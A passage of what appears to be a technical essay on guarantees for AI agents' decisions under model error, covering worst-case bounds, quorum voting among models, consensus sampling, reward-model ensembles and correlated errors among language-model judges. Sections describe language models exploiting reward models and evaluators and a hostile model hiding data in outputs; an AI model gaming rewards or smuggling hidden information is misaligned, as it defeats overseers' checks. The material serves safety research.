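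A model can be cautious enough, meaning it doesn't understate the chance of a crash, and still be wrong about almost everything else. A model that counted every slowdown as a crash would be one example. Such a model is of little use to the agent if its estimate is so high that the agent rejects the patch, as happens with the 5% model. But if the true chance is 3%, rejecting the patch is correct, and every cautious-enough model leads the agent to do so.

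This condition is easier to argue for because it concerns a single number and allows errors in one direction. Suppose a patch passes 160 independent trial installations without a crash. If its true chance of a crash were 1.9% or more, it would pass all 160 less than 5% of the time. The designer can therefore defend a model with a 1.9% crash chance at 95% confidence, without knowing how often the patch causes slowdowns or why it crashes. The patch is still worth 0.062 under that model, so the agent may install it.

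*Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Lam, 2016) shows how much weaker this condition is in practice. Lam simulated a seller estimating the expected loss from ordering 30 units, based on 30 observations of demand. The usual method builds a set large enough to contain the true distribution about 95% of the time. The resulting interval contained the true expected loss in 99.6% of 1,000 runs when there were five possible levels of demand, and in every run when there were ten. Lam's smaller set, sized for one unknown number instead of a whole distribution, gave intervals that contained the true loss in 94.1% and 94.4% of runs, close to the intended 95%. When demand is continuous, Lam's set cannot contain the true distribution, because it includes only distributions over the values already observed. Its bounds on the expected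 value still reach the intended confidence as the data grow.

The argument can fail if the agent chooses the action after seeing the evidence. Suppose it tests 1,000 candidate patches, each with a true crash rate of 3%. Each has about a 0.8% chance of passing 160 trials without a crash, so about eight will pass. The agent approves those eight, and each is worth −1.06. The 95% claim was correct for each patch considered separately, but by approving only the patches that passed, the agent selected the ones for which the claim was wrong.

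Fang and colleagues likewise point out that their method's guarantee for each fixed decision need not hold for the decision that an optimiser picks using the same data. The remedy is a bound that holds for all the candidates at once. For 1,000 patches, the designer could divide the 5% allowance for error equally among them, which raises the number of clean trials needed from about 160 to about 520. Fang and colleagues do something similar for continuous decisions by covering their range with a fine grid. Their margin still shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size.

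More data does not help when the models share a mistake that makes them overrate an action. An agent that searches for the action with the highest lower expectation favours actions that all its models overrate, and a wider search exposes it to more of them. If it can search every possible list of payoffs, it will find bets like the maintenance contract, and it is protected only if the truth lies inside the hull. A cautious-enough model is therefore a reasonable basis for approving an action that someone else proposed for independent reasons, but a weaker basis for approving one that the agent found by optimising against the same models.

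### How much an error can cost

To work out how much the agent can lose when the truth lies slightly outside the hull, we measure how far outside it lies using total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event, and it equals the amount of probability we would have to move to turn one model into the other. Let d be the distance from the truth to the nearest point of the hull, and let R be the difference between the action's best and worst payoffs.

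The nearest point of the hull gives the action at least its lower expectation. To get from there to the truth we move an amount d of probability. The most this can cost is Rd, when all of it moves from the best outcome to the worst. Therefore

true V(a) ≥ the lowest V(a) over the models − R × d.

For the patch the range is 2 − (−100) = 102. If the true chance of a crash is 3%, the nearest point of the hull is 1%, so d is 0.02 and the bound is

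0.98 − 102 × 0.02 = −1.06,

which is exactly the patch's true value. At a true chance of 1.5% the bound is 0.47, again the true value. A patch that is certain to fail lies 0.99 from the hull, and the bound drops to −100, the worst payoff possible. This is also the lower expectation of an agent that admits every distribution. As the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) explains, a worst case over all distributions is simply the worst outcome.

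The bound is also exact for the maintenance contract. Its payoffs span 1,100 and the truth is only about 0.0018 from the hull, but the product is 2, enough to turn an expected gain of 1 into an expected loss of 1. In general, a minimax argument shows that for any truth outside the closed hull, some action with range R falls short by the full R × d. Improving on the bound would require knowing more about the action or about the kind of error the models make.

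Dividing the lower expectation by the range gives the largest error that an approval can tolerate. For the patch this is 0.98/102, or about 0.96 percentage points, so the designer could promise that installing the patch does no worse than the status quo if the truth is within that distance of the hull. This promise is easier to defend than one that requires one of the models to be exactly right, although nobody can observe the distance directly. If the status quo is also uncertain, the designer has to compare the same weighted average with the truth for both courses and add the two errors.

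The tolerance for the contract is only 0.09 points. A maxmin agent that could accept only one of the two would still choose the contract, because its lower expectation is 1 and the patch's is 0.98. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, object that worst-case methods optimise robustness without measuring it. They propose measuring it by *worst-case sensitivity*, the rate at which expected cost rises as the true distribution moves away from the model in the worst direction. For total variation, this is the gap between the highest and the lowest payoff. They suggest plotting expected cost against sensitivity to show when giving up a little expected value would make a decision much more robust. On such a plot, the contract would have an advantage of 0.02 over the patch but almost eleven times its sensitivity.

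The bound is also less useful for catastrophes, because they widen the range. If a crash counted as a loss of a million instead of 100, an approval with a lower expectation of 0.98 would hold only if the error were no more than about one in a million. A promise about the probability of harm avoids this problem, since a probability has a range of 1. If the committee's theories could be off by 0.02, it would have to raise its bound on the patch's chance of a crash from 1% to 3%.

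*Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2016) reviews what statisticians can do when they know that a model is only approximate. It begins with diagnostics, such as plots and summary statistics, that identify the decisions most sensitive to error. It then covers more formal methods, which vary the model within a neighbourhood and check whether the best action changes. One method takes the worst case over a ball in relative entropy around the model. Another uses a flexible prior centred on the model to average over possible errors.

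The simplest diagnostic for the patch is a graph of expected value against the chance of a crash. The second model's estimate of that chance is less than one percentage point from the break-even chance of 1.96%, which would be a good reason to run more tests before relying on it.

### Errors over many steps

Now suppose the agent installs a patch every day for 50 days and a crash takes the system down permanently. In the second model, the daily chance of a crash is 1%, but the true chance is 3%. Under the model, the system has a 60.5% chance of surviving all 50 installations, while the true chance is 21.8%. An error of 2 percentage points in the daily chance of a crash therefore leads to an error of about 39 points in the chance of surviving all 50 days.

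*Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) separates the two causes. Response error arises when the simulator is wrong about the reward in the current state. State-displacement error, the part that builds up over time, arises when earlier mistakes have left the simulated system in a different state from the real one.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive the largest gap that per-step model errors can produce between predictions and the truth. They track the overlap between the two, defined as one minus the total variation distance. If the model's error is at most 0.02 at every step, each step preserves at least 98% of the overlap. After 50 steps at least 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, remains, so the distance can be at most about 0.64. A model reaches this bound if, for example, it treats a permanent crash as impossible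 when the true chance is 2% per step. After 50 steps it still predicts a running system, but there is about a 64% chance that the system is down.

Many papers use a simpler bound that adds up the errors from each step. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) bounds the distance after H steps by H times the error per step, up to a maximum of 1. With an error of 0.02 per step, the bound reaches 1 after 50 steps and no longer excludes anything.

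Lobel and Parr also bound the error in total value. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the model's estimate of a policy's total value over 50 steps can be wrong by up to 18.2. The older simulation lemma gives a bound of 24.5. Over an unlimited future with a discount factor of 0.99, the maximum value is 100, and Lobel and Parr's bound is about 66. The older lemma gives 198, almost twice the largest possible error.

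When the agent uses the model to choose a policy, its loss can be as much as twice the model's value error, because the model's estimate may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the best one. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* points out that the agent still chooses correctly if the best option's true value exceeds the next best by more than twice the value error.

These results apply to a set only if one fixed model in it stays close to the truth at every step. It is not enough for some weighted average of the models to be close at each step. In the earlier example, a coin always lands heads under one model and always lands tails under the other. If the coin is actually fair, the truth at each toss is exactly the fifty-fifty average of the two models. But a bet that two tosses will match is certain to win under both models, while it actually wins half the time. The distance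 from the truth to the hull is therefore zero for a single toss and 0.5 for a pair. The hull result still applies to sequences, but the averages have to be of the models' probabilities for whole histories.

So a per-step error that looks small may be far too large for a long-horizon promise. Under the worst-case bound, keeping the total distance below 0.02 over 50 steps requires an error of at most about 0.0004 per step. The bound cannot be tightened much further. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr as concluding that the dependence on the horizon is structural, and argues that improvements must come from training simulators for a different objective.

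The worst case assumes that mistakes are permanent. If the operators restore the system the day after each crash, the model's probability that the system is running on day 50 differs from the true probability by only about 2 percentage points. The losses still add up, since 50 patches are worth −53 in total instead of the promised 49 or more, but the error per day no longer grows.

*On Training in Imagination* (2026) derives a similar effect for deterministic systems in which small differences between states grow or shrink at a limited rate. With a discount factor of 0.99, its bound multiplies the effect of a dynamics error by about 9 if differences shrink by a tenth at each step. The multiplier is 100 if differences stay the same, and the bound fails if they grow by more than about 1% per step. Showing that the system recovers from disturbances may therefore strengthen a long-horizon guarantee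 more than slightly improving the model.

Another option is to promise less. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that pursue sequences of goals in a fully observed environment. It proves that if the sequences may be long enough, an agent with a fixed policy that is not optimal will exceed any given failure rate below 100% on some goal. The paper proposes certifying individual transitions on which many plans depend, such as logging in to a website, instead. The method tests the agent on goals that involve repeating a transition up to a set number of times. If the agent makes no errors, 49 repetitions are enough to determine its implied probability for that transition to within one percentage point.

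This helps when a plan passes through a few bottlenecks, but a plan that depends on 50 such transitions could still drift by about 0.4. The certification algorithm also takes the true transition probability as an input, so its user must already know that probability for each transition they want to certify.

Bounds on learning also include a separate term for misspecification. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves such a bound for agents that learn over repeated episodes. It leaves open whether the dependence on the horizon can be improved. Its definition of misspecification requires the error to be small at every point.

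All of these results take the error per step as given, so a long-horizon promise depends on where that figure came from. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) proves a simulation lemma that covers policies that depend on the whole history and holds for any two models. But the paper also uses a bound on how well its model fits the data, which assumes that the true model is in the set. A designer who takes the 0.02 error per step from a result of this kind is therefore making the same assumption, which the long-horizon bound was supposed to avoid.

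## Counting votes, and checking whether the models share their errors

Under unanimity, one cautious-enough model can stop a harmful action. The supermajority rule removes this protection, because no single model can veto an action, even if it is right. Suppose an agent has ten models of the patch and installs it if at least eight approve. Nine models give a 1% chance of a crash, and the tenth gives the true chance, 3%. The agent installs the patch by nine votes to one, though its true expected value is −1.06. The truth-in-set assumption holds here, but it doesn't help, because the other models outvote the true one.

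### How many models have to be cautious enough

Let k be the number of models and m the quorum, the number of approvals that the rule requires. If fewer than m models overrate an action, any m approvals must include one from a cautious-enough model. That model does not overstate the gain, so the action really is an improvement. The rule is therefore safe for an action if at least

k − m + 1

of the models are cautious enough about it. With ten models that means one for unanimity, three for a quorum of eight and five for a quorum of six.

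It also takes k − m + 1 rejections to block an action. A designer who requires three rejections instead of one must therefore argue that three models are cautious enough. Three copies of one well-supported model would meet this condition, but they would always vote the same way, so that model could again block an action by itself.

The same count determines when the rule gives a lower bound on the action's true value. If we list the ten expected values from lowest to highest, a quorum of eight approves the action when the third-lowest is above 0, the value of the status quo. The true value is at least as high as the third-lowest exactly when three or more models are cautious enough. In the nine-to-one vote, the third-lowest value is 0.98, but only one model is cautious enough, and the true value is far below 0.98.

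A model can stop a harmful action without being cautious enough in the strict sense. If the true chance of a crash is 3%, a model that puts it at 2% is too optimistic, but it still rejects the patch because 2% is above the break-even chance of about 1.96%. The condition also applies to each action separately, so different models can be the cautious ones for different actions, and nobody has to know which.

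Voting looks very safe if the models make their mistakes independently. Suppose each of the ten has a 20% chance of approving a harmful patch. With independent mistakes, all ten approve it about once in ten million cases, at least eight approve it about once in 13,000, and at least six approve it 0.6% of the time. If the ten are copies of one model, the chance that the vote approves the patch is 20%, whatever the quorum.

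### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* uses a similar counting argument for models that produce text or images. The method must be able to sample from each of the k models and calculate the probability each model gives to any output. The designer chooses s, the number of models they expect to be safe, and R, the maximum number of attempts. The algorithm works as follows.

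1. Pick one of the k models at random and sample an output from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to that output.
3. Return the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these figures divided by the average of all k.
4. If the output is rejected, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

For example, with three models and s = 2, one model might produce a certain harmful output with probability 0.3 while the other two each produce it with probability 0.0001. The average of all three is about 0.1, so the output comes up in about one round in ten. The average of the two smallest is 0.0001, so the algorithm accepts the output only about one time in a thousand when it comes up. The chance that a round returns it is therefore 0.0001, the same as if all three models had given it probability 0.0001.

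This works for every output, because the average over all k models cancels. A round returns an output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest figures for it. When we add this up over all harmful outputs, the total cannot exceed the average risk of any fixed group of s models, including the s safest. There are at most R rounds, so

risk ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models.

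Let Z be the probability that a round returns anything at all. The algorithm abstains if all R rounds fail, which has probability

(1 − Z)^R.

With R = 10 and an average risk of 0.0001, the risk is at most 0.001. If Z is 0.3, the algorithm abstains about 2.8% of the time. The paper's appendix implies a tighter limit when Z is known, because the factor multiplying the average risk never exceeds 1/Z. In this example 1/Z is about 3.3, so the risk is at most about 0.00033.

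The guarantee does not assume that any model is true. These models generate outputs rather than describe an environment, and the inequality compares the algorithm's risk with theirs. It holds for any k distributions and any set of harmful outputs, even if nobody can list or recognise those outputs. But to conclude that the risk is low, the designer has to assume that at least s models are safe on the given prompt, which the paper calls "neither trivial nor inherently justified". If every model has a 3% risk on some prompt, the bound for R = 10 is 30%, or 10% with the tighter factor.

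The number s plays the same role as k − m + 1 in a vote. With s = 1, one safe model is enough for the risk bound, but a single hostile model can veto every output by giving probability zero to everything the others might produce, which forces the algorithm to abstain. In general, it takes s such models to force abstention. The paper's limit on abstention therefore requires more than half of the models to be safe, which leaves fewer than s that could be hostile.

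The safe models must overlap as well as form a majority. If two out of three models are safe and overlap by 0.2 (a total variation distance of 0.8), Z is at least 0.1 and the chance of abstention is at most 0.9^R. Two sensible models may easily overlap by much more on a yes-or-no decision. But a long answer can express the same content in many ways, and each model may give more probability to different wording. Two harmless models can then give very little probability to each other's outputs.

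If Z is 0.01, ten rounds end in abstention 90% of the time. Getting the abstention rate below 5% takes 299 rounds, which raises the risk factor to about 95. The paper acknowledges that ordinary language models may overlap very little and suggests ways to increase the overlap, such as having large models give short hints to a small, more trusted model, which then writes the answer.

The algorithm also limits how much information a hostile model can hide in an answer. In effect, such a model can only influence whether the algorithm abstains and, if not, which of R samples from the safe models it returns. These choices can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or about 3.5 bits for R = 10. The limit applies to each prompt, so the total hidden information can grow over repeated use.

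For each of 30 prompts, the main experiment used three sources based on the image generator Janus-Pro-7B. Two were ordinary, and the third hid a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in its images. Picking a source at random would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 never returned one. It abstained on 37% of prompts with R = 1, 23% with R = 2, 10% with R = 3 and none with R = 4.

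These results are close to what the formula gives. The two ordinary sources had the same distribution, and the hostile source gave probability zero to their images, so Z was about 1/2 and the expected abstention rates were 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%. The experiment confirms that the mechanism works when the safe models overlap completely, which is the easiest case. With only 30 prompts, seeing no failures is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 12%. A second experiment, on random 64-bit strings, showed the same trade-off between risk and abstention.

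*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that never abstains. If all R rounds fail, it goes back to the rejected outputs and returns one of them, chosen by a rule that compares the probabilities the models gave. The bound on its risk then has an extra term:

R × average risk of the safe models + (1 − Z)^R × ρ,

where ρ is the chance that the fallback output is harmful. With the earlier figures and a ρ of 0.5, the bound rises from 0.001 to about 0.015. The paper treats the extra term as negligible because it shrinks as R grows. But if Z is 0.01 and R is 10, the algorithm reaches the fallback 90% of the time, and the term is larger than everything else.

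In the paper's simulations where fewer than half of the models were unsafe, the variant returned an answer from a safe model in 83% of runs, compared with 20% for the original algorithm. But the variant always answers, while the original abstained in 72% of runs. The variant also returned more answers from unsafe models, in 17% of runs compared with about 8%. When the unsafe models colluded, these shares rose to about 32% and 16%. The variant is more useful, but abstaining may be the better default for a designer whose main concern is harm.

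### Ensembles of reward models

Any of these counting conditions can fail if many models make the same mistake. Researchers ran into this problem early in work on reward models, which learn from human comparisons to score a language model's answers. Developers then train the language model to get high scores. If training goes on long enough, the scores often keep rising while the answers get worse, because the language model has learned to give answers that the reward model overrates.

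In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce overoptimization by scoring each answer with the lowest of five reward models' scores, which is the maxmin rule applied to single answers. They expected this to work as long as at least one of the five did not overestimate the true reward. The five models shared a starting model and training data and differed only in their random seeds. A larger reward model stood in for human judgement. It labelled the training data, with a quarter of the labels flipped in some runs to imitate human disagreement, and measured the final results.

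When the language model generated up to 12,500 answers and returned the one with the best score, the method kept quality, as judged by the larger model, from declining as the number of answers grew. Simple averaging still led to a decline when the labels were noisy. The ensembles improved final performance over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. When Coste and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, taking the worst case reduced the decline but did not eliminate it, so they also had to add a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

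*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reported less favourable results using human preference data. The researchers pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. They then compared ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared pretraining. In one summarisation test, the ensembles averaged their members' scores and a larger reward model served as the evaluator. It preferred the selected summaries to the original model's 90% of the time with separate pretraining and 87.3% with shared pretraining, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. The researchers also tried taking the minimum score, but it performed worse overall.

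Eisenstein and colleagues then identified five flaws in the outputs that the ensembles did not prevent, because all the members rewarded them. A chat assistant trained on an ensemble's scores wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with only about 8% in the human data. When a summarization model was trained for quality, its summaries became twice as long and copied more from the source. When it was trained for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. The researchers suggest that training pushes the language model towards answers unlike any in the reward models' data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

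The two studies are compatible. Taking the worst case across the members protects against errors that at least one member avoids, but the five habits show that sometimes every member makes the same error. Separate pretraining made the members more diverse, but they still learned from the same human comparisons.

Later work has found the same limit. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training on a reward model carries over to the true reward when the two are close enough, and uses this to explain why averaging several reward models helps, but averaging cannot remove an error that they all share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that disagreement among the judges does not reveal such an error. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained on the verdicts of several evaluators at first improved at school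 mathematics. With further training, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned faulty reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Models from different companies can still share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. On another, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on errors somewhat more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

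The pattern also appears in specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on 14.1% of the questions the vote was wrong even though some model had the correct answer.

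Forecasting is a closer comparison for an agent that relies on probabilities. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the forecasts of three models from different companies on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

Statisticians often summarise such correlations as an effective number of independent votes. If n models have an average correlation ρ between their errors, that number is

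n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The effective number of independent votes never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between the models' errors, however many models vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared the verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models counted as about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar models could count as more than about 2.6.

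Unanimous answers were also unreliable in Kohli's data. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one. A unanimity rule would have caught some of these cases, because the models did not always give the same wrong answer. But of the 319 items on which all nine agreed, they were wrong on 29, or about 9%, compared with about 0.01% in Kohli's simulation of independent judges. People disagree about some of the items, which may make the models look worse than they are. But the effective number of votes was also about two on a different task where the panel was right 93% of the time.

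*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studies models that judge which of two answers is better. The main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompt styles each. The average correlation between judges was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent votes. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were much more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent.

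Company names were a poor guide to independence in these tests. Leading models from different companies had about the same correlation as three Google models had with one another, but a leading model and a small open model had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five open models to a panel of six leading ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority from 90% to 91.5%. A panel of just the three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached 93.3%, so a more diverse panel is not always more accurate.

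More sophisticated ways of counting votes have not solved the problem. Kohli tried methods that give better judges more weight, but they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Hossain and colleagues designed rules that discount votes from models with similar errors, but no rule they tested worked best for every pattern of errors. When they used a small set of trusted examples to choose a rule for eight new datasets, the choice was a plain majority vote each time.

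### Ten votes are not ten opinions

A designer also needs to know how often all the models are wrong together, and Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that the correlations between pairs of models do not determine this. We can see why by returning to the ten models that each have a 20% chance of approving a harmful patch and giving their errors the correlation of 0.21 that Hossain and colleagues measured.

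Many patterns of error could produce that correlation. Some patches may be harder to judge than others, so that the chance of error varies smoothly from patch to patch (the table uses a beta distribution). Or the models may share a blind spot, so that they all give the same verdict on 21% of harmful patches, and that verdict is wrong one time in five. On the rest, they err independently. The table shows the chance that the rule approves a harmful patch.

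| Approvals required | Independent errors | Some patches harder than others | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0.00001% | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| 8 of 10 | 0.008% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| 6 of 10 | 0.6% | 8.6% | 4.7% |

The last two columns have the same error rate for each model, the same correlation between every pair and the same 3.5 effective votes. But raising the quorum from six to ten cuts the risk about 40-fold when difficulty varies, and hardly at all when the models share a blind spot. So a designer who knows only the average correlation cannot tell whether a stricter quorum is worth the useful actions it would block.

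Chen's measurements suggest that blind spots are common enough to matter. All 67 models in the study were wrong on 5.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with about 2% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. The estimate rests on only 17 questions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. The models may also have given different wrong answers, which a unanimity rule would detect. But when the models can only approve or reject, they necessarily agree if they are all wrong.

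The most direct check is to count joint failures. The designer collects harmful actions whose outcomes are known, shows them to all the models and records how often enough models approve the same action to form a quorum. If a quorum of eight approves none of 300 harmful patches, its true failure rate on patches of that kind is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Testing the models one at a time would reveal each model's error rate but not how often the errors coincide.

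When there are too few known cases, it may help to compare how the models write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a file compressor to do this for 38 models. If two models' answers compress much better together than separately, the texts share patterns. They adjusted the measure for how often each character appeared and compared it with the models' errors on ten unrelated benchmarks. Shared errors, corrected for chance, were about half as common among the most different pairs as among the most similar ones, but even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would produce. After they controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between difference in writing and shared errors was only about −0.22. The measure could help a designer choose which models to put on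 a panel, but the correlation is too weak to support a guarantee.

A count of joint failures applies only to actions like those tested. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, reward models that performed almost equally well on ordinary data shared errors that appeared once a language model had been trained against those reward models. If the agent searches for actions that its models will approve, the designer should take the test cases from that search. A random sample of patches may contain few of the bad ones that all ten models approve.

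## Widening the set, and when one model can again block everything

If every model in the set can make the same mistake, no voting rule will reliably catch it. A designer can enlarge the set with distributions unlike any of the original models, until the truth is probably among them. But under unanimity or maxmin, any one of the added distributions can block an action, so widening the set may bring back the single-model veto. Whether it does depends on how far the designer widens the set and how large a loss the action could cause.

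### When the set contains every distribution

The safest set contains every distribution over the possible outcomes, so it must contain the true one if the designer has listed the outcomes correctly. But for each outcome, the set also contains a distribution that makes that outcome certain. An action can beat the status quo under all of these only if it is better in every outcome. The weaker version of the rule, which accepts ties, requires the action to be at least as good in every outcome. The remaining distributions add no requirement, because each is a weighted average of the certain ones. Decision theorists call this condition dominance.

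The patch fails the test because installing it is worse than doing nothing if it brings the system down. Most useful actions fail it too. Suppose an attack on the unpatched system would also result in −100. Installing the patch is better if there is an attack and the patch works, and worse if there is no attack and the patch brings the system down. Neither option dominates, so an agent that follows unanimity leaves the system alone. A maxmin agent compares the worst outcomes, which are both −100, and is indifferent. Neither result depends on how likely the attack is.

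A designer can reach this limit by choosing too large a radius. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) notes that sets based on transport distance (explained below) reach it once the radius equals the largest distance between any two outcomes. The method then reduces to ordinary worst-case optimisation, which ignores probabilities.

### What partial widening costs

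A more modest approach, due to the statistician Peter Huber, mixes each model with an arbitrary one. The original model gets weight 1 − ε, and the remaining weight ε can go to any distribution at all. For the patch, the worst addition is a model under which a crash is certain, so the lower expectation becomes

(1 − ε) × 0.98 + ε × (−100) = 0.98 − 100.98ε.

This falls below zero once ε exceeds 0.98/100.98, or about 0.97%. An agent that gives an arbitrary model even 1% of the weight will therefore not install the patch.

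The result is very different for an action that cannot lose much. For example, a change to a display setting might gain 1 if it works and lose 1 if it fails, with a 1% chance of failure under the least favourable model. Its lower expectation is also 0.98, but the agent accepts it until ε reaches 0.98/1.98, or about 49%. In general, the agent accepts an action with a lower expectation of g and a worst loss of L as long as ε is below g/(g + L).

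Other ways of widening show the same contrast. The table gives the point at which the agent stops accepting each action.

| Way of widening | Patch (worst loss 100) | Display setting (worst loss 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on an arbitrary model | 0.97% | 49% |
| Total variation distance | 0.0096 | 0.49 |
| Relative-entropy radius | 0.0036 | 1.61 |

The last row describes a ball around the 1% model, containing every distribution whose relative entropy from that model is at most r. The ball includes a crash chance of p if

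p ln(p/0.01) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.99) ≤ r.

The left side is about 0.0036 at the break-even chance of 1.96% and about 0.0132 at the true chance of 3%. A ball large enough to contain the truth is therefore much larger than one that just blocks the patch. Mixing also blocks the patch well before it covers the truth, which takes an ε of about 2.02%. The block is correct here, because the patch's true value is −1.06.

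But the agent's choice depends only on its set, so a ball with a radius of 0.0132 also blocks the patch when the true chance of a crash is 1%. The agent then gives up a gain of 0.98 on every patch. If the designer is unsure whether the true chance is 1% or 3%, widening the set this far helps on average only if the probability that it is 3% is at least about 48%.

For a single proposed action, widening the set up to the threshold doesn't change what the agent does, but it extends the promise of no loss to more possible truths, up to a crash chance of 1.96%. Beyond the threshold, the agent rejects the patch, and the designer can promise only what the status quo provides.

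Widening is more useful when it separates a fragile action from a robust one. A maxmin agent rated the maintenance contract described earlier slightly above the patch, but the contract lost money in reality. Its worst payoff was −999, so it fails once ε passes 0.1%. Any ε between 0.1% and 0.97% therefore blocks the contract but allows the patch. A designer can look for such a range by calculating g/(g + L) for the actions the agent is likely to consider.

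A supermajority rule does not avoid the problem if the designer widens every model. With ε at 2%, the patch's value falls to −1.04 under the 1% model and −0.24 under the 0.2% model, so it fails under both and cannot meet any quorum.

The relative-entropy threshold also shows how little a distribution has to differ from the 1% model to block the patch. If the true chance of a crash were 1.96%, it would take about 820 installations, on average, to build up odds of 20 to 1 against the 1% model. An agent with less data than that cannot easily rule out the distribution that blocks the patch.

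*Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Shapiro, Zhou and Lin, 2023) shows that, for a small radius r, the worst-case expected cost exceeds the ordinary expected cost by about σ√(2r), where σ is the standard deviation of the cost. The patch's payoff has a standard deviation of about 10.1 under the 1% model, so the formula gives a blocking radius of 0.0047, while the exact figure is 0.0036. The approximation is too optimistic here because the standard deviation does not reflect how lopsided the payoffs are. A designer worried about rare, large losses should calculate the worst case directly.

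Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove a general version of the trade-off. If the agent's concern about distributions outside its set stays the same function of distance, enlarging the set never raises the value of its best option. They add that the agent may worry less about misspecification once its set is larger, which could reverse the result.

### The shape of the set

A designer also has to decide which distributions count as close to a model. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out a serious weakness of relative entropy as the measure of closeness. If a model gives an outcome probability zero, so does every distribution in a relative-entropy ball around it, whatever the radius. Suppose the patch could also erase the backups, but both of the agent's models give this probability zero. The agent could then widen its set until it rejected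 almost everything and still have no protection against losing the backups.

Reversing the two distributions in the formula removes this weakness. The reversed ball can include new outcomes, though it cannot exclude any that are possible under the model. With a radius of 0.01, up to about 1% of the probability can move to outcomes that are impossible under the model. If erasing the backups counts as a loss of 10,000, a one-in-10,000 chance of it is enough to block the patch. The set now covers the missing outcome, but its effect on the agent depends on the worst loss the designer has thought to list.

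The reversed form also has a statistical advantage. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, it gives the least conservative confidence bounds for large samples if the set's radius shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of observations. For a patch that crashes in 1% of trials, the 95% bound stops blocking the patch after about 460 trials. The bound covers only sampling error, so if the trial machines differ from the real ones, more trials shrink the set around the wrong value.

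Balls based on total variation can also include new outcomes, but according to the survey, most of the literature uses a restricted version that leaves them out. Whether a guarantee covers new outcomes therefore depends on which version it uses.

Transport distance accounts for how different the outcomes are. It treats each distribution as a pile of sand and measures the least effort needed to reshape one pile into the other, where moving sand farther takes more effort. The set can therefore include distributions that give some probability to an outcome that has probability zero under the model, but the farther that outcome is from those that are likely under the model, the less probability they can give it.

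With this measure, the lower expectation falls by at most the radius times the steepest slope of the payoff. Suppose the designer measures distance in hours of downtime, and the loss builds up evenly over a 50-hour outage. The payoff then falls by 102 over 50 hours, or 2.04 per hour, and the agent stops accepting the patch at a radius of about 29 minutes of average downtime. If the same loss builds up over one hour, the slope is 102 per hour and the limit is about 35 seconds. Transport distance therefore penalises actions whose payoff drops sharply after a small change. The designer also decides what counts as a small change, and a different scale would give different limits.

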